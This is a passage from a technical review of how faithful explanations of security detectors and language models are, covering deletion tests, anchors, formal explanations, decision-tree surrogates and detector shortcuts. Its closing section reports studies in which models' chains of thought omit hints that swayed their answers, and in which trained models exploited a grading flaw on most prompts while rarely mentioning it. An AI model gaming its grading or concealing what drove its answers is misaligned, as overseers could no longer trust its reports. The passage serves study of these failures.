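| JavaScript and time zone | 0.90 | 0 |
| Page count | 0 | 0.90 |
| Every feature in the file | 0.90 | 0 |

The explanation that names only JavaScript gets a perfect sufficiency score, but its comprehensiveness score is no better than that of an explanation that names the page count, which the detector ignores. From both scores, a tester can infer that JavaScript is enough for the verdict and that something else must be enough too, but not what it is. Neither score penalises padding, so an explanation that lists every feature does as well as one that names only the right two. Warnecke and colleagues measured separately how many features an explanation marks as relevant, partly because an explanation can pass a deletion test by marking nearly everything.

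Scores like these mean little without a comparison, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored words picked at random. On movie reviews, LIME clearly beat random words on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.330. Attention weights, the numbers inside a network that set how strongly it draws on each word, did poorly on e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs. Deleting the words with the most attention gave a comprehensiveness of 0.105, little better than the 0.081 for random words. Attention did worse than random words on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487), which means that keeping only the words with the most attention preserved the model's answer less well than keeping only random ones.

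The movie reviews also show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. Attention weights were a closer match than LIME to the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

A more basic objection is that deletion creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on, such as a review reduced to 1% of its words. If the score falls, the deletion may have removed evidence the model relied on, or the model may simply be reacting to a strange input. The choice of replacement can make this problem better or worse. For DAMD, Warnecke and colleagues replaced instructions with one that does nothing, which can occur in a real program. For VulDeePecker, they replaced words of code with rows of zeros, which don't correspond to any code.

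One remedy, which DeYoung and colleagues mention as ROAR, is to retrain the model after each deletion so that the altered inputs resemble its training data. But retraining produces a different model. A PDF detector retrained on files without JavaScript would learn to rely on the time zone, and its scores would show how much information the data still holds, not what the original detector used.

DeYoung and colleagues describe how best to measure faithfulness as an open question, and it remains unresolved. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes later refinements, such as blurring the model's internal representation of a word instead of deleting it. Sun still regards comprehensiveness and sufficiency as specific diagnostic tests, because they can remove useful context and detect only one kind of dependence between explanation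 and prediction.

### Anchors: rules that nearly always hold

An explanation method can also aim for sufficiency from the start, as the Anchor method does. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, judge a rule *A*, such as "the file contains JavaScript", by its precision:

prec(A) = E over D(z|A) of [ 1 if f(x) = f(z), otherwise 0 ].

D(z|A) is the collection of altered copies *z* of the input that satisfy the rule. Precision is the share of those copies that get the same label as the original. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. They could not run the model on every possible copy, so they estimated precision from samples and required only that P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05.

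The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most promising candidates and draws more samples for the ones that are hardest to tell apart. If several rules pass, it chooses the one with the largest coverage, which is the share of altered copies a rule applies to. Coverage can take a lot of computation to calculate, and *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that the default program for text picks the shortest rule instead.

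A rule covers inputs beyond the one it explains, so researchers can test it on inputs that they didn't use to find it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for three kinds of model on data about incomes, reoffending and loans. When an anchor applied to a new case, it correctly predicted the model's output 93% to nearly 100% of the time, compared with 66% to 81% for LIME's weights. However, an anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of cases on average.

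In a study with 26 students, the anchors also helped people recognise when they did not know what a model would do. On one set of questions about a picture, students who had seen one anchor predicted the model's answer for 32% of the questions and were right 93% of the time. With one LIME explanation, they predicted it for 72% and were right 58% of the time. After two explanations on the income data, however, the students were slightly more accurate with LIME.

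For the PDF file, the rules "contains JavaScript" and "carries the time zone" both have a precision of 1. If 10% of the altered copies contain JavaScript and 30% carry the time zone, the search returns the time zone rule because it has more coverage. If the percentages are reversed, the search returns the JavaScript rule, even though the detector is the same.

The 5% of exceptions an anchor permits are also more serious in security than in film reviews. Suppose a different detector flags every file with JavaScript unless the file has a digital signature, and 2% of the altered copies have one. The rule "contains JavaScript" then has a precision of 0.98 and passes, although it fails for every signed file. Attackers choose their files deliberately and may well send signed ones.

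Anchors for borderline predictions can be very specific. Ribeiro and colleagues show an income prediction that the model made with a probability of only 0.57. Its anchor needed nine of the person's twelve attributes, so it did little more than describe that person. They also acknowledge that two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same input.

### Explanations with a formal guarantee

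Abductive explanations leave no room for exceptions. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) defines one as a set *H* of features that meets two conditions:

- (a) *H* is a sufficient feature set in the strict sense, for every possible input and not just nearly every one;
- (b) no smaller set contained in *H* satisfies (a).

Condition (b) rules out padding.

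Sampling cannot establish (a), because nobody may have sampled the one input that is an exception. Researchers instead translate the detector into a logical formula and use a solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy such formulas, to look for a counterexample. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts with every feature fixed at its actual value and frees them one at a time. After each step, the solver looks for values of the free features that would change the predicted class. If it finds any, the procedure fixes the newly freed feature again and includes it in the explanation. Otherwise, the feature stays free.

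Suppose the program frees JavaScript first. The time zone still holds the PDF's score at 0.95, so there is no counterexample, and the program removes JavaScript from the explanation. Freeing the time zone as well allows a counterexample, so the program keeps the time zone, and the explanation is "time zone". If the program frees the time zone first, the explanation is "JavaScript". Both explanations are correct and minimal, and the order of the steps determines which one the analyst sees.

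*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* presents condition (b) as identifying the inputs that the model relies on. This is true in the sense that the explanation contains nothing superfluous, but the model may still rely on inputs that the explanation leaves out.

The guarantee has other limits:

- It covers the predicted class but not the model's confidence, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* stresses. An abductive explanation of a "malicious" verdict may apply equally to files that score 0.51 and 0.99, which matters to a team that works through its alerts in order of score.
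- It ranges over every combination of feature values, including some that no real file could have. The program may then keep a feature only because of an impossible file. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) proposes definitions that take account of which inputs can occur.
- It can be expensive. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, report that fast algorithms exist for several families of models, while for others the calculation is hard. For complex models they check condition (a) only on a sample of inputs, and the guarantee then extends no further than that sample.

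### One sufficient set does not exclude another

The PDF file, like the 02:10 transfer, has two sufficient feature sets with no feature in common. Proving that one set is sufficient does not show whether the detector has others. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) notes that one input can have several abductive explanations of different sizes, and looks for the smallest. A short explanation is easier to read, but the smallest one may not be the one an analyst would want to know about. In the PDF example, both sufficient sets contain a single feature, so size does not distinguish them.

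The number of alternative explanations can grow very quickly. For example, a detector might examine ten pairs of features and flag a file if at least one feature from each pair is present. A file with all twenty features then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 abductive explanations, one for each way of picking a feature from every pair. An analyst who sees only one of them sees ten of the twenty features that could matter.

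A contrastive explanation can reveal what a sufficient set omits. Létoffé and colleagues define it as a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction. The PDF has only one, JavaScript and the time zone together, because changing either alone does nothing, and this explanation exposes the artefact. But if the detector flagged only files with both features, the one abductive explanation would name both, and each of the two contrastive explanations would name only one.

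Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and researchers can calculate the full list of either kind from the full list of the other. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation. A full list of either kind therefore contains every relevant feature, but a single explanation may omit some.

Shapley values deal with the PDF better than a single sufficient set does. Measured against a file with neither feature, they split the increase of 0.90 into 0.45 for each feature, as they did for volume and destination in the toy detector, so the time zone appears on the chart next to JavaScript. However, a detector that requires both features also gives 0.45 to each, because the first feature added contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.90. The same chart can therefore describe a detector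 that flags every file from that time zone and one that flags only files with both features. Only the first detector would raise false alarms on harmless files from that time zone that contain no JavaScript.

Létoffé and colleagues object to SHAP on stronger grounds. One of their examples is a model with two yes-or-no features, both equal to 1 in the case being explained. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. Fixing the first feature at 1 guarantees the output, so only the first is relevant. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only the first known, 1.25 with only the second known and 1 with both known. Learning the first feature raises the average by 0.25 if it is learned before the second and lowers it by 0.25 if it is learned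 after, so its Shapley value is 0, while the irrelevant second feature gets 0.25.

They call such scores misleading. A defender of SHAP could reply that Shapley values measure how far each feature shifts the average output, and that the second feature does shift it. But an analyst is likely to read a score of zero as "this played no part", which is wrong here. Létoffé and colleagues propose calculating Shapley values instead from a quantity that is 1 if a set of features is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In their example, the first feature then gets all the credit. In the PDF example, each feature gets 0.5, again whether the detector needs one of them or both.

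### Randomising the detector

Another test changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to methods that highlight the influential pixels of an image. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, starting at the output layer and working down, and reran the methods on the same image after each step. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network has learned.

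In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its explanations look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they reveal nothing about the real relationship between images and labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the last image-processing layer of the network, changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients, hardly changed even when all the parameters were random. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model or training data.

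Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The signs of its scores bore no relation to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the same pixels still stood out, and the outline of a bird remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake explanations from a network trained on random labels for legitimate ones.

This matters for malware, where Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients. With the usual baseline of zeros, any feature an app lacks gets a score of zero, whatever the network has learned, because its value equals the baseline. An app may have only a few dozen features out of many thousands, so even an untrained network's explanation would list only features the app has, and some would probably look suspicious. A security team that runs this test should therefore compare the signs and rankings of the scores rather than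 rely on whether the list looks sensible.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a method can pass without explaining anything. For example, a program that turned the network's parameters into arbitrary scores would produce new scores whenever the parameters changed. The PDF explanation that names only JavaScript could also pass, as long as it changed when the detector's parameters were randomized.

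A method's failure on the test may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. This time Guided Backpropagation passed. Its maps highlighted the right object and differed visibly from those of a random network. It probably failed earlier because, when an image contains only one object, the maps of trained and untrained networks have little else to highlight.

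People can also deliberately manipulate an explanation so that it no longer reflects the model's behaviour. Warnecke and colleagues found no strong defence against this for any of the six explanation methods they studied.

### Why deletion tests fit language models badly

The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests which alter the input are unsuitable for language models' self-explanations. These tests assume that a model gives similar answers to similar inputs when its reasoning is similar, and that each part of the input contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg had already identified these as assumptions behind much of the research on faithfulness. Language models violate them in several ways, according to the paper.

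The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an answer that changes after a deletion may not have changed because of it. Even a trivial change, such as removing a comma, can alter an answer. A model may also refuse the task if the text has gaps. If testers fill the gaps with replacement text, that text may introduce patterns that the model responds to. Finally, a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which models kept predicting the sentiment of a text after researchers had removed every word that expressed sentiment.

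Better experiments can partly account for randomness and sensitivity to wording. Testers can run each prompt many times and compare deleting the cited evidence with deleting random words, as DeYoung and colleagues did for smaller models. If the verdict changes in 30% of runs without the cited evidence and 25% of runs without random words, the explanation has little support. If the figures are 90% and 5%, randomness and sensitivity to wording are unlikely to explain the difference.

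Knowledge from training is harder to control for. Suppose a language model labels a script malicious and cites an encoded command in it, but the verdict stays the same when a tester deletes the command. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that such a result can itself be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. It may be, but the PDF detector also kept its score when the tester deleted JavaScript, which was a genuine reason for the score, because another feature supported it too. Similarly, the language model may have recognised the script's file name from a report in its training data, even though the command would have been enough without the name. The tester can check for this in the PDF by deleting both features, but deleting text from a prompt does not remove what the language model remembers from training.

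Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same language model. Sun trained models to score better on one measure of how faithful their written reasoning is, then applied other measures. Scores on those measures did not reliably improve, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of good results on others.

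## Accurate explanations of unreliable detectors

A faithful explanation of a wrong verdict can make the mistake look justified. *PROVEX* reports this problem in a tool meant to earn analysts' trust.

The tool explains KAIROS, an intrusion detector that turns a computer's activity into a graph. The points in the graph are processes, files and network connections, and the links are events, such as a program reading a file. KAIROS predicts the type of each event from earlier events and uses the size of its error as the event's anomaly score. It raises an alert when high scores gather around the same processes or files over several 15-minute windows. The explanation shows the links that contributed most.

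On a recorded attack, the explanations scored well for faithfulness, with a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15. One highly ranked link showed a web server starting a command shell, which was part of the attack. Deleting that link cut the anomaly score by 78% and cancelled the alert. Deleting low-ranked links cut the score by only 1% to 3%, and the alert remained.

During the clean-up after the attack, KAIROS also flagged some harmless but rare events, such as a maintenance process behaving atypically. The explanations correctly reported what KAIROS had reacted to. *PROVEX* says that such an explanation "might justify a false positive" but may also help the analyst spot the mistake. An analyst who learns that KAIROS reacted only to an uncommon maintenance job can close the alert, and the developers can use the case to improve the model.

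This reply is reasonable but untested. The paper's evidence that the explanations are useful comes from the researchers' own study of one attack and from feedback from peers. The analyst also has to recognise the maintenance job. KAIROS measures only how surprising an event is, so an accurate explanation of any of its alerts means only "this rarely happens here", whether the cause is an intruder or an administrator. Surprising events are also fairly common. In the test, 9.1% of the 118,635 events passed the threshold for a high score.

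### Good reasons and thin ones

Warnecke and colleagues also read their detectors' explanations as an analyst would. For the PDF detector Mimicus+, the explanations of malicious verdicts mostly featured the number of JavaScript elements. An analyst would readily accept this reason, since attackers often put JavaScript in malicious PDFs. Half of the dataset's 10,000 files are malicious. JavaScript appears in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the benign ones, so a file with JavaScript has a 94% chance of being malicious.

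The same evidence is much weaker where malicious files are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 PDFs arriving at a company is malicious, and that JavaScript is as common in each group as before. Of 100,000 files, 88 malicious ones and 5,994 benign ones would contain JavaScript, so only 1.4% of the files with JavaScript would be malicious. The explanation would be the same in both settings. Warnecke and colleagues point out that an attacker could also evade the detector by leaving JavaScript out or disguising it.

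Other influential features had little to do with security, such as the number of pages in US letter format or the number of trailer sections, which help a program navigate the file. Warnecke and colleagues regard these as artefacts. One of the top features for malicious files is based on the time zone of the creation date, like the artefact in the invented PDF detector.

In the Android detector Drebin+, malicious verdicts had better grounds than benign ones. The explanations of malicious verdicts named the permission to send text messages and functions that read information about the phone and its SIM card. These features fit the behaviour of known malware such as FakeInstaller, which secretly sends messages to premium-rate numbers. For several benign apps, however, the main reasons were the touchscreen, the launcher menu and the internet permission, which Warnecke and colleagues regard as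 an artefact. An analyst who closes an alert on these grounds relies on features that an attacker's app probably has too.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) traced a similar artefact to the way researchers collect apps. In a large public collection, most benign apps come from Google Play, while much of the malware comes from Chinese app stores. The team first trained detectors on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, then replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. The share of malware detected fell from 96% to 85% with one set of features and from 88% to 73% with another.

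The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as benign. The detector had therefore learned, at least in part, to tell app stores apart. A link to Google's store would hardly look suspicious in the explanation of a single app.

### A detector that never saw the bug

Explanations of the decisions of VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, often highlighted semicolons, brackets and equals signs. Warnecke and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had overfitted, learning peculiarities of its training data. Arp and colleagues checked the whole training set and found an opening bracket among the ten most influential tokens in 61% of the code samples, although brackets are common in both safe and vulnerable code.

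A highlighted bracket does not prove that a detector relies on an artefact, since brackets also mark the arrays and function calls where overflows happen. But Arp and colleagues had further evidence that VulDeePecker did. Some buffer sizes appeared almost exclusively in safe code. Of 116 buffers with room for 32 characters, 115 were in samples without a vulnerability. With false positives at 2.9%, a linear model that used only runs of three tokens found 96% of the vulnerable samples, compared with 82% for VulDeePecker's neural network. The network therefore probably relied on combinations of telltale tokens rather than the logic of the code.

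VulDeePecker also discards information that it would need to find the bugs. It cuts each sample off after 50 tokens and replaces numbers with placeholders such as INT0 and INT1. The network therefore cannot compare the two sizes in the sample that copies 100 characters into a buffer for 50, although a developer who sees both placeholders highlighted may think that it did. Even when the verdict "vulnerable" is correct, a faithful explanation of this detector cannot include the fact that 100 is more than 50.

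Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found artefacts of this sort clearly present in a fifth of them. In some others they could not tell, because the researchers had not tried to explain their models' decisions. They recommend explanation methods for finding artefacts, despite the methods' limits. They add that the same correlation can be an artefact for one purpose and a valid signal for another, so developers should first define what the detector is supposed to learn.

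### Copying a detector with a decision tree

Each explanation so far covers one input, but an artefact may become obvious only when someone sees how the detector treats many inputs. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called TRUSTEE to show this. It trains a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the input, to imitate the detector, and an expert can then read the tree.

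TRUSTEE works in six steps, for which Jacobs and colleagues suggest the following settings as a starting point:

1. Run the detector on its training data and record its answers. These answers replace the original labels.
2. Draw a random 30% of the data, split it into a training part and a test part, and train a tree on the training part to predict the detector's answers.
3. Find the test inputs on which the tree and the detector disagree. Add them to the data again, with the detector's answers, so that later trees see more of the difficult cases.
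4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times and keep the tree that imitates the detector best.
5. Cut this tree down to the ten branches that handle the most inputs.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times and choose the tree that agrees most often with the others.

The last step guards against an unlucky sample producing a misleading tree. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the procedure 50 times without this step, most trees agreed closely with one another, but a few agreed with the rest only about 80% of the time.

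The tree's fidelity measures how well it imitates the detector. For detectors that assign labels, TRUSTEE uses the F1 score,

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R),

and treats the detector's answers as the correct ones. For the label "malicious", *P* is the share of the tree's "malicious" answers that the detector also gives, and *R* is the share of the detector's "malicious" answers that the tree reproduces. A fidelity of 1 means that they agree on every input tested. For detectors that output a number, TRUSTEE uses R², which measures how much of the variation in the detector's scores the tree reproduces. Neither measure takes account of the truth, so a tree that copies all of a detector's mistakes can score 1.

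Fidelity trades off against readability. One tree had 899 nodes before pruning, far too many for a person to follow. Jacobs and colleagues therefore give up some fidelity to get a short tree, and argue that its largest branches are usually enough to reveal a problem.

### What the trees exposed

The clearest shortcut was in a neural network that separates VPN traffic from other traffic, with almost perfect published results. A decision tree with three questions reproduced all its decisions on the test data. The questions concerned three bytes near the start of each recording that have nothing to do with VPNs. The recordings of ordinary traffic all began with an Ethernet header, while about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked one. The same byte position therefore held part of a hardware address in ordinary traffic and a protocol number in most VPN recordings.

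Jacobs and colleagues then changed those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. According to the tree, the network should now have misclassified all of them, but the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955 because it could use other shortcuts. Its performance fell to about chance only after they altered the first 128 of the 784 bytes. The tree had correctly identified one sufficient feature set but had missed the alternatives, despite a fidelity of 1.

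Another case shows how a plausible explanation can hide an artefact. Heartbleed is an attack in which a server receives a short message that claims to be long, and replies with extra data from its memory. Jacobs and colleagues studied a random forest trained on CICIDS-2017, the public traffic collection. The tree first split the traffic by whether the server had sent an unusually large packet. An expert would expect such a packet in a Heartbleed attack.

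When Jacobs and colleagues removed this feature, the total waiting time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. Whoever recorded the attacks had left the connections open between messages, which made both values unusually high. The researchers generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed each connection once the data had leaked. The server's packets were about as large as before, so the tree's first test should have picked out these attacks, but the forest detected none of them.

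This is an extreme case because the original data contained very few Heartbleed attacks, with only three in the test portion. Still, the tree had a fidelity of 0.99 before pruning and a reason an expert would endorse, and neither indicated the failure.

A third detector, nPrintML, reads individual bits of packet headers. Its tree relied on the "time to live", a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and falls by one at each router. This counter distinguished attacks from benign traffic in the dataset because the attacks came from outside the network, the benign traffic came from inside, and the attackers' machines ran particular operating systems. Jacobs and colleagues removed these bits and other prominent ones and retrained the model several times. With only one optional header field left, it still reached an F1 score of 0.990. On traffic from a university campus,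 it detected none of 1,344 flows that a conventional intrusion detection system had flagged as denial-of-service attempts.

The fourth, Kitsune, gives network traffic an anomaly score. In a test with Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and other connected devices, its tree showed that it relied mainly on traffic volume. High volume is a sensible sign of Mirai, which floods its targets with packets, but the simulated attack's volume was unrealistically high, with about six times as many packets per second as normal traffic. When Jacobs and colleagues spread the attack packets out over time, Kitsune's scores for them fell into the range of benign traffic. Arp and colleagues found that a simple rule based on packet volume detected 99.6% of the attack traffic at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 88% for Kitsune.

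Jacobs and colleagues could fully reproduce only a few detectors, including these four, and they stress that their findings are not representative of the field. They also warn that TRUSTEE can show that a detector is unreliable but not that it is reliable. An expert still has to read the tree, work out what a feature such as "byte 49" means and design a test.

Another explanation method may also give the expert a different account of the same detector. Kumar and Thing (2024) applied methods including TRUSTEE and SHAP to intrusion detectors for connected devices. The explanations conflicted for most of the detectors, and some detectors were more prone to artefacts than others.

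### Testing a feature in a second environment

An artefact predicts the label in the data where the detector learned it, but usually not elsewhere. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, use this difference to find artefacts without an expert. Their method needs a large training set and a smaller labelled verification set from another time or network. It repeats four steps:

1. Train the model on the training set and measure its accuracy on the verification set.
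2. Use an explanation method to find the five features that matter most to the model.
3. Remove each of the five in turn, retrain the model and measure its accuracy on the verification set again.
4. Permanently remove the feature whose absence helped most, or hurt least.

Finally, the method keeps the version of the model that did best on the verification set. If a feature matters a great deal in training but removing it improves accuracy elsewhere, it is probably an artefact. The method uses the explanation only to find candidates, and uses data from the second environment to choose between them.

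Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the task of identifying the service, app or website behind encrypted traffic. This task differs from attack detection but uses similar features. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for random forests in the hardest setting, which simulated use at a later time and in a different network.

| Task | Test data from the training environment | New environment, all features | New environment, after removals |
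|---|---|---|---|
| Six types of service over a VPN | 53.9 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| 27 apps, recorded a month apart | 66.5 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| 25 apps, in different versions | 70.5 | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| 120 websites | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Zhao and colleagues improved every score in the new environment, in one case more than threefold, but the results remained poor. The original detectors had always been worse than they appeared, and the researchers consider the final figures a more realistic measure of how hard the task is without the shortcuts.

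The method also found an artefact that nobody had reported. Every packet carries a checksum, a number computed from its contents to reveal transmission errors. The machines that recorded the app traffic left this calculation to their network cards, so all packets in one connection showed the same value. This value worked like a serial number for the connection. The researchers who built the dataset had recorded the apps one after another, so the range a number fell in indicated the app.

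This discovery partly depended on luck. Zhao and colleagues had no recordings from a second network, so they simulated one by changing the internet addresses and timestamps in the existing data. They already knew these features might be artefacts, and they acknowledge some circularity. They discovered the checksum problem because changing the addresses required recomputing the checksums. The method cannot find an artefact that is the same in both datasets, and removing one feature at a time can miss artefacts that arise only from a combination of features.

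### Malware or just another compiler

An artefact can be hard to notice even when a detector's test results are nearly perfect. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program, on 184,103 Windows files. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, was 0.999993. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, MalConv detected 99.92% of the malware.

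Canale then excluded from the training data all benign files built with one toolchain, the set of programs that turns source code into an executable. The group included ordinary software such as Python and PowerShell. When these files appeared in testing, MalConv's AUC fell to 0.958, and it gave 18% of them a malware score above 0.999.

Although its AUC was still 0.958, the detector had become useless at any practical threshold. So many benign files scored at the very top of the scale that a threshold strict enough to keep false positives at 1% missed all the malware. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, MalConv would have sent 29.9% of the unfamiliar benign files for closer examination, compared with 0.09% of the familiar ones. It had learned which toolchains produce benign files and treated an unfamiliar one as a sign of malware.

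A model that instead used structural features of the files, such as header information, performed much better, with an AUC of 0.9996 on the same withheld files. Canale recommends running such a model alongside one that reads raw bytes. He also found format-related shortcuts on other systems. On Linux, 61% of the benign programs but only 0.85% of the malware used a layout that lets a program run from any position in memory. On macOS, the AUC of a model based on file headers fell from 0.999 to 0.54, barely better than chance, once the malware no longer came in a format that supports several types of processor.

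Canale found the Windows artefact by withholding data, without using an explanation method. A faithful explanation of one of MalConv's false alarms would presumably highlight byte patterns left by the compiler. Few analysts could distinguish these patterns from the traces of an attack, and they would have little reason to check when the score is above 0.999.

### Artefacts nobody is looking for

An artefact is easier to find in an explanation if one already suspects it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help people who do not know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artefacts in training data and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tried three types of explanation: feature attributions, measures of how strongly a model responds to a concept chosen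 by a person, and rankings of the training examples behind a prediction.

None of the three was effective when the user did not already know about the artefact. They did especially poorly on artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it did not. An analyst could therefore miss a real artefact or lose confidence in a sound detector.

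*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, with a subtitle stating that some explanations "may be effective" for the same purpose. It also covers artefacts unknown to the user, and compares explanations of models that rely on an artefact with explanations of models that do not. If the two sets of explanations differ, they contain some information about the artefact. But a security team usually has only one detector and no clean version to compare it with, so an analyst might not notice anything wrong even if the difference is measurable.

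The security studies partly support the hopeful view. Jacobs and colleagues did not know in advance that a VPN detector would depend on the presence of Ethernet headers, and the checksum artefact surprised Zhao and colleagues. Network features may be easier to investigate than a blurred background, because a header field has a documented meaning that an expert can look up. But published cases are mostly successes, and nobody can count the artefacts that explanations failed to reveal. Jacobs and colleagues found the VPN detector's remaining shortcuts only when they tampered with its input.

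These researchers also had advantages that an analyst working through a queue of alerts lacks. They had the training data, could retrain or tamper with the detectors, and had time to trace a strange feature back to its source. They could also look at thousands of decisions together. A bracket, a store address or a large packet looks harmless in the explanation of one alert and becomes suspicious only when it appears in most of the others.

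## Explanations written by language models

The explanations in the last three sections came from separate programs that probed a detector or imitated it. A language model can write its own explanation in the same reply as the verdict. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish three forms of self-explanation. The model can list the input words that mattered most, describe a change that would have altered its answer, or write out intermediate steps towards the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought.

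### How a model comes to write a reason

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the whole text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. The verdict and the reason are two stretches of this text. For an alert *x*, a verdict *y* and a reason *r*, the order determines how their joint probability breaks down:

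verdict first: P(y, r | x) = P(y | x) · P(r | x, y)

reason first: P(y, r | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

If a language model writes its verdict on an alert before its reason, the reason cannot have influenced the verdict. The model has already written "benign", for example, and continues with text that is likely to follow that word. A reason written first can influence the verdict, because it is part of the text from which the model calculates the next token. But the alert is part of that text too, and the verdict may depend on the alert alone.

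A model that labels a data theft benign because of the program's name could still cite the transfer's size and hour, whether it writes the explanation before or after the verdict. If it explains afterwards, it would add what people usually write about routine backups, but it could also write the same sentence first and still choose "benign" because of the name. Neither procedure compares the stated reason with the calculation that produced the verdict.

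Herrewijnen and colleagues cite Sarkar's argument that a model's explanation is unlikely to be genuine introspection, because the model has no information about its own prediction process. They also cite evidence that asking for an explanation can change the answer. If a security team tests a model on verdicts alone and then deploys it with explanations, its accuracy may therefore be higher or lower than the team measured.

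### Influences that the explanation leaves out

Researchers cannot look up a model's true reasons for an answer, but they can add a cue that influences the answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks, with cues in the prompt that favoured a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' chains of thought gave other reasons for the favoured answer and almost never mentioned the cue.

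Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the effect with a question about whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. When "plausible" was option (B), the model chose (B) and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose (B) again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders don't usually take throw-ins. Either explanation would satisfy a casual reader, who could tell that the order of the options influenced the answer only by comparing the two responses.

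Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, often fail to mention hints that influence their answers, according to *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They asked each question with and without the hint and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where they could exploit a flaw in the grading. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

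The tests count omissions of one planted influence, so they don't establish that the rest of the explanation is false. They also use hints that require no working out. A model can copy a suggested answer without writing about it, but on a hard problem it may have to write down intermediate results because it needs them later. The chain of thought may well be more informative in such cases. Opinion among researchers has shifted somewhat in this direction. Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for Google DeepMind's safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, give their impression that the team's work has moved the field away from the belief that "chain of thought is often unfaithful".

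Another kind of test interferes with the model's reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues describe two versions by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the chain of thought short or inserted a mistake into it, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on the written steps to reach it. For the 02:10 transfer, a tester could change the step "the destination is unfamiliar" to "the destination is our backup provider". If the model still concluded "malicious", that step would have had little influence, though the volume alone might have been enough for that conclusion.

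*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a measure that also penalises models for citing influences that had no effect. A tester inserts a piece of text Δ into each prompt and records two values. The influence *I* is 1 if the insertion changes the verdict and 0 otherwise, and the mention *M* is 1 if the explanation cites Δ and 0 otherwise. The score is their correlation over the whole dataset:

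Phi-CCT = Corr(I, M)

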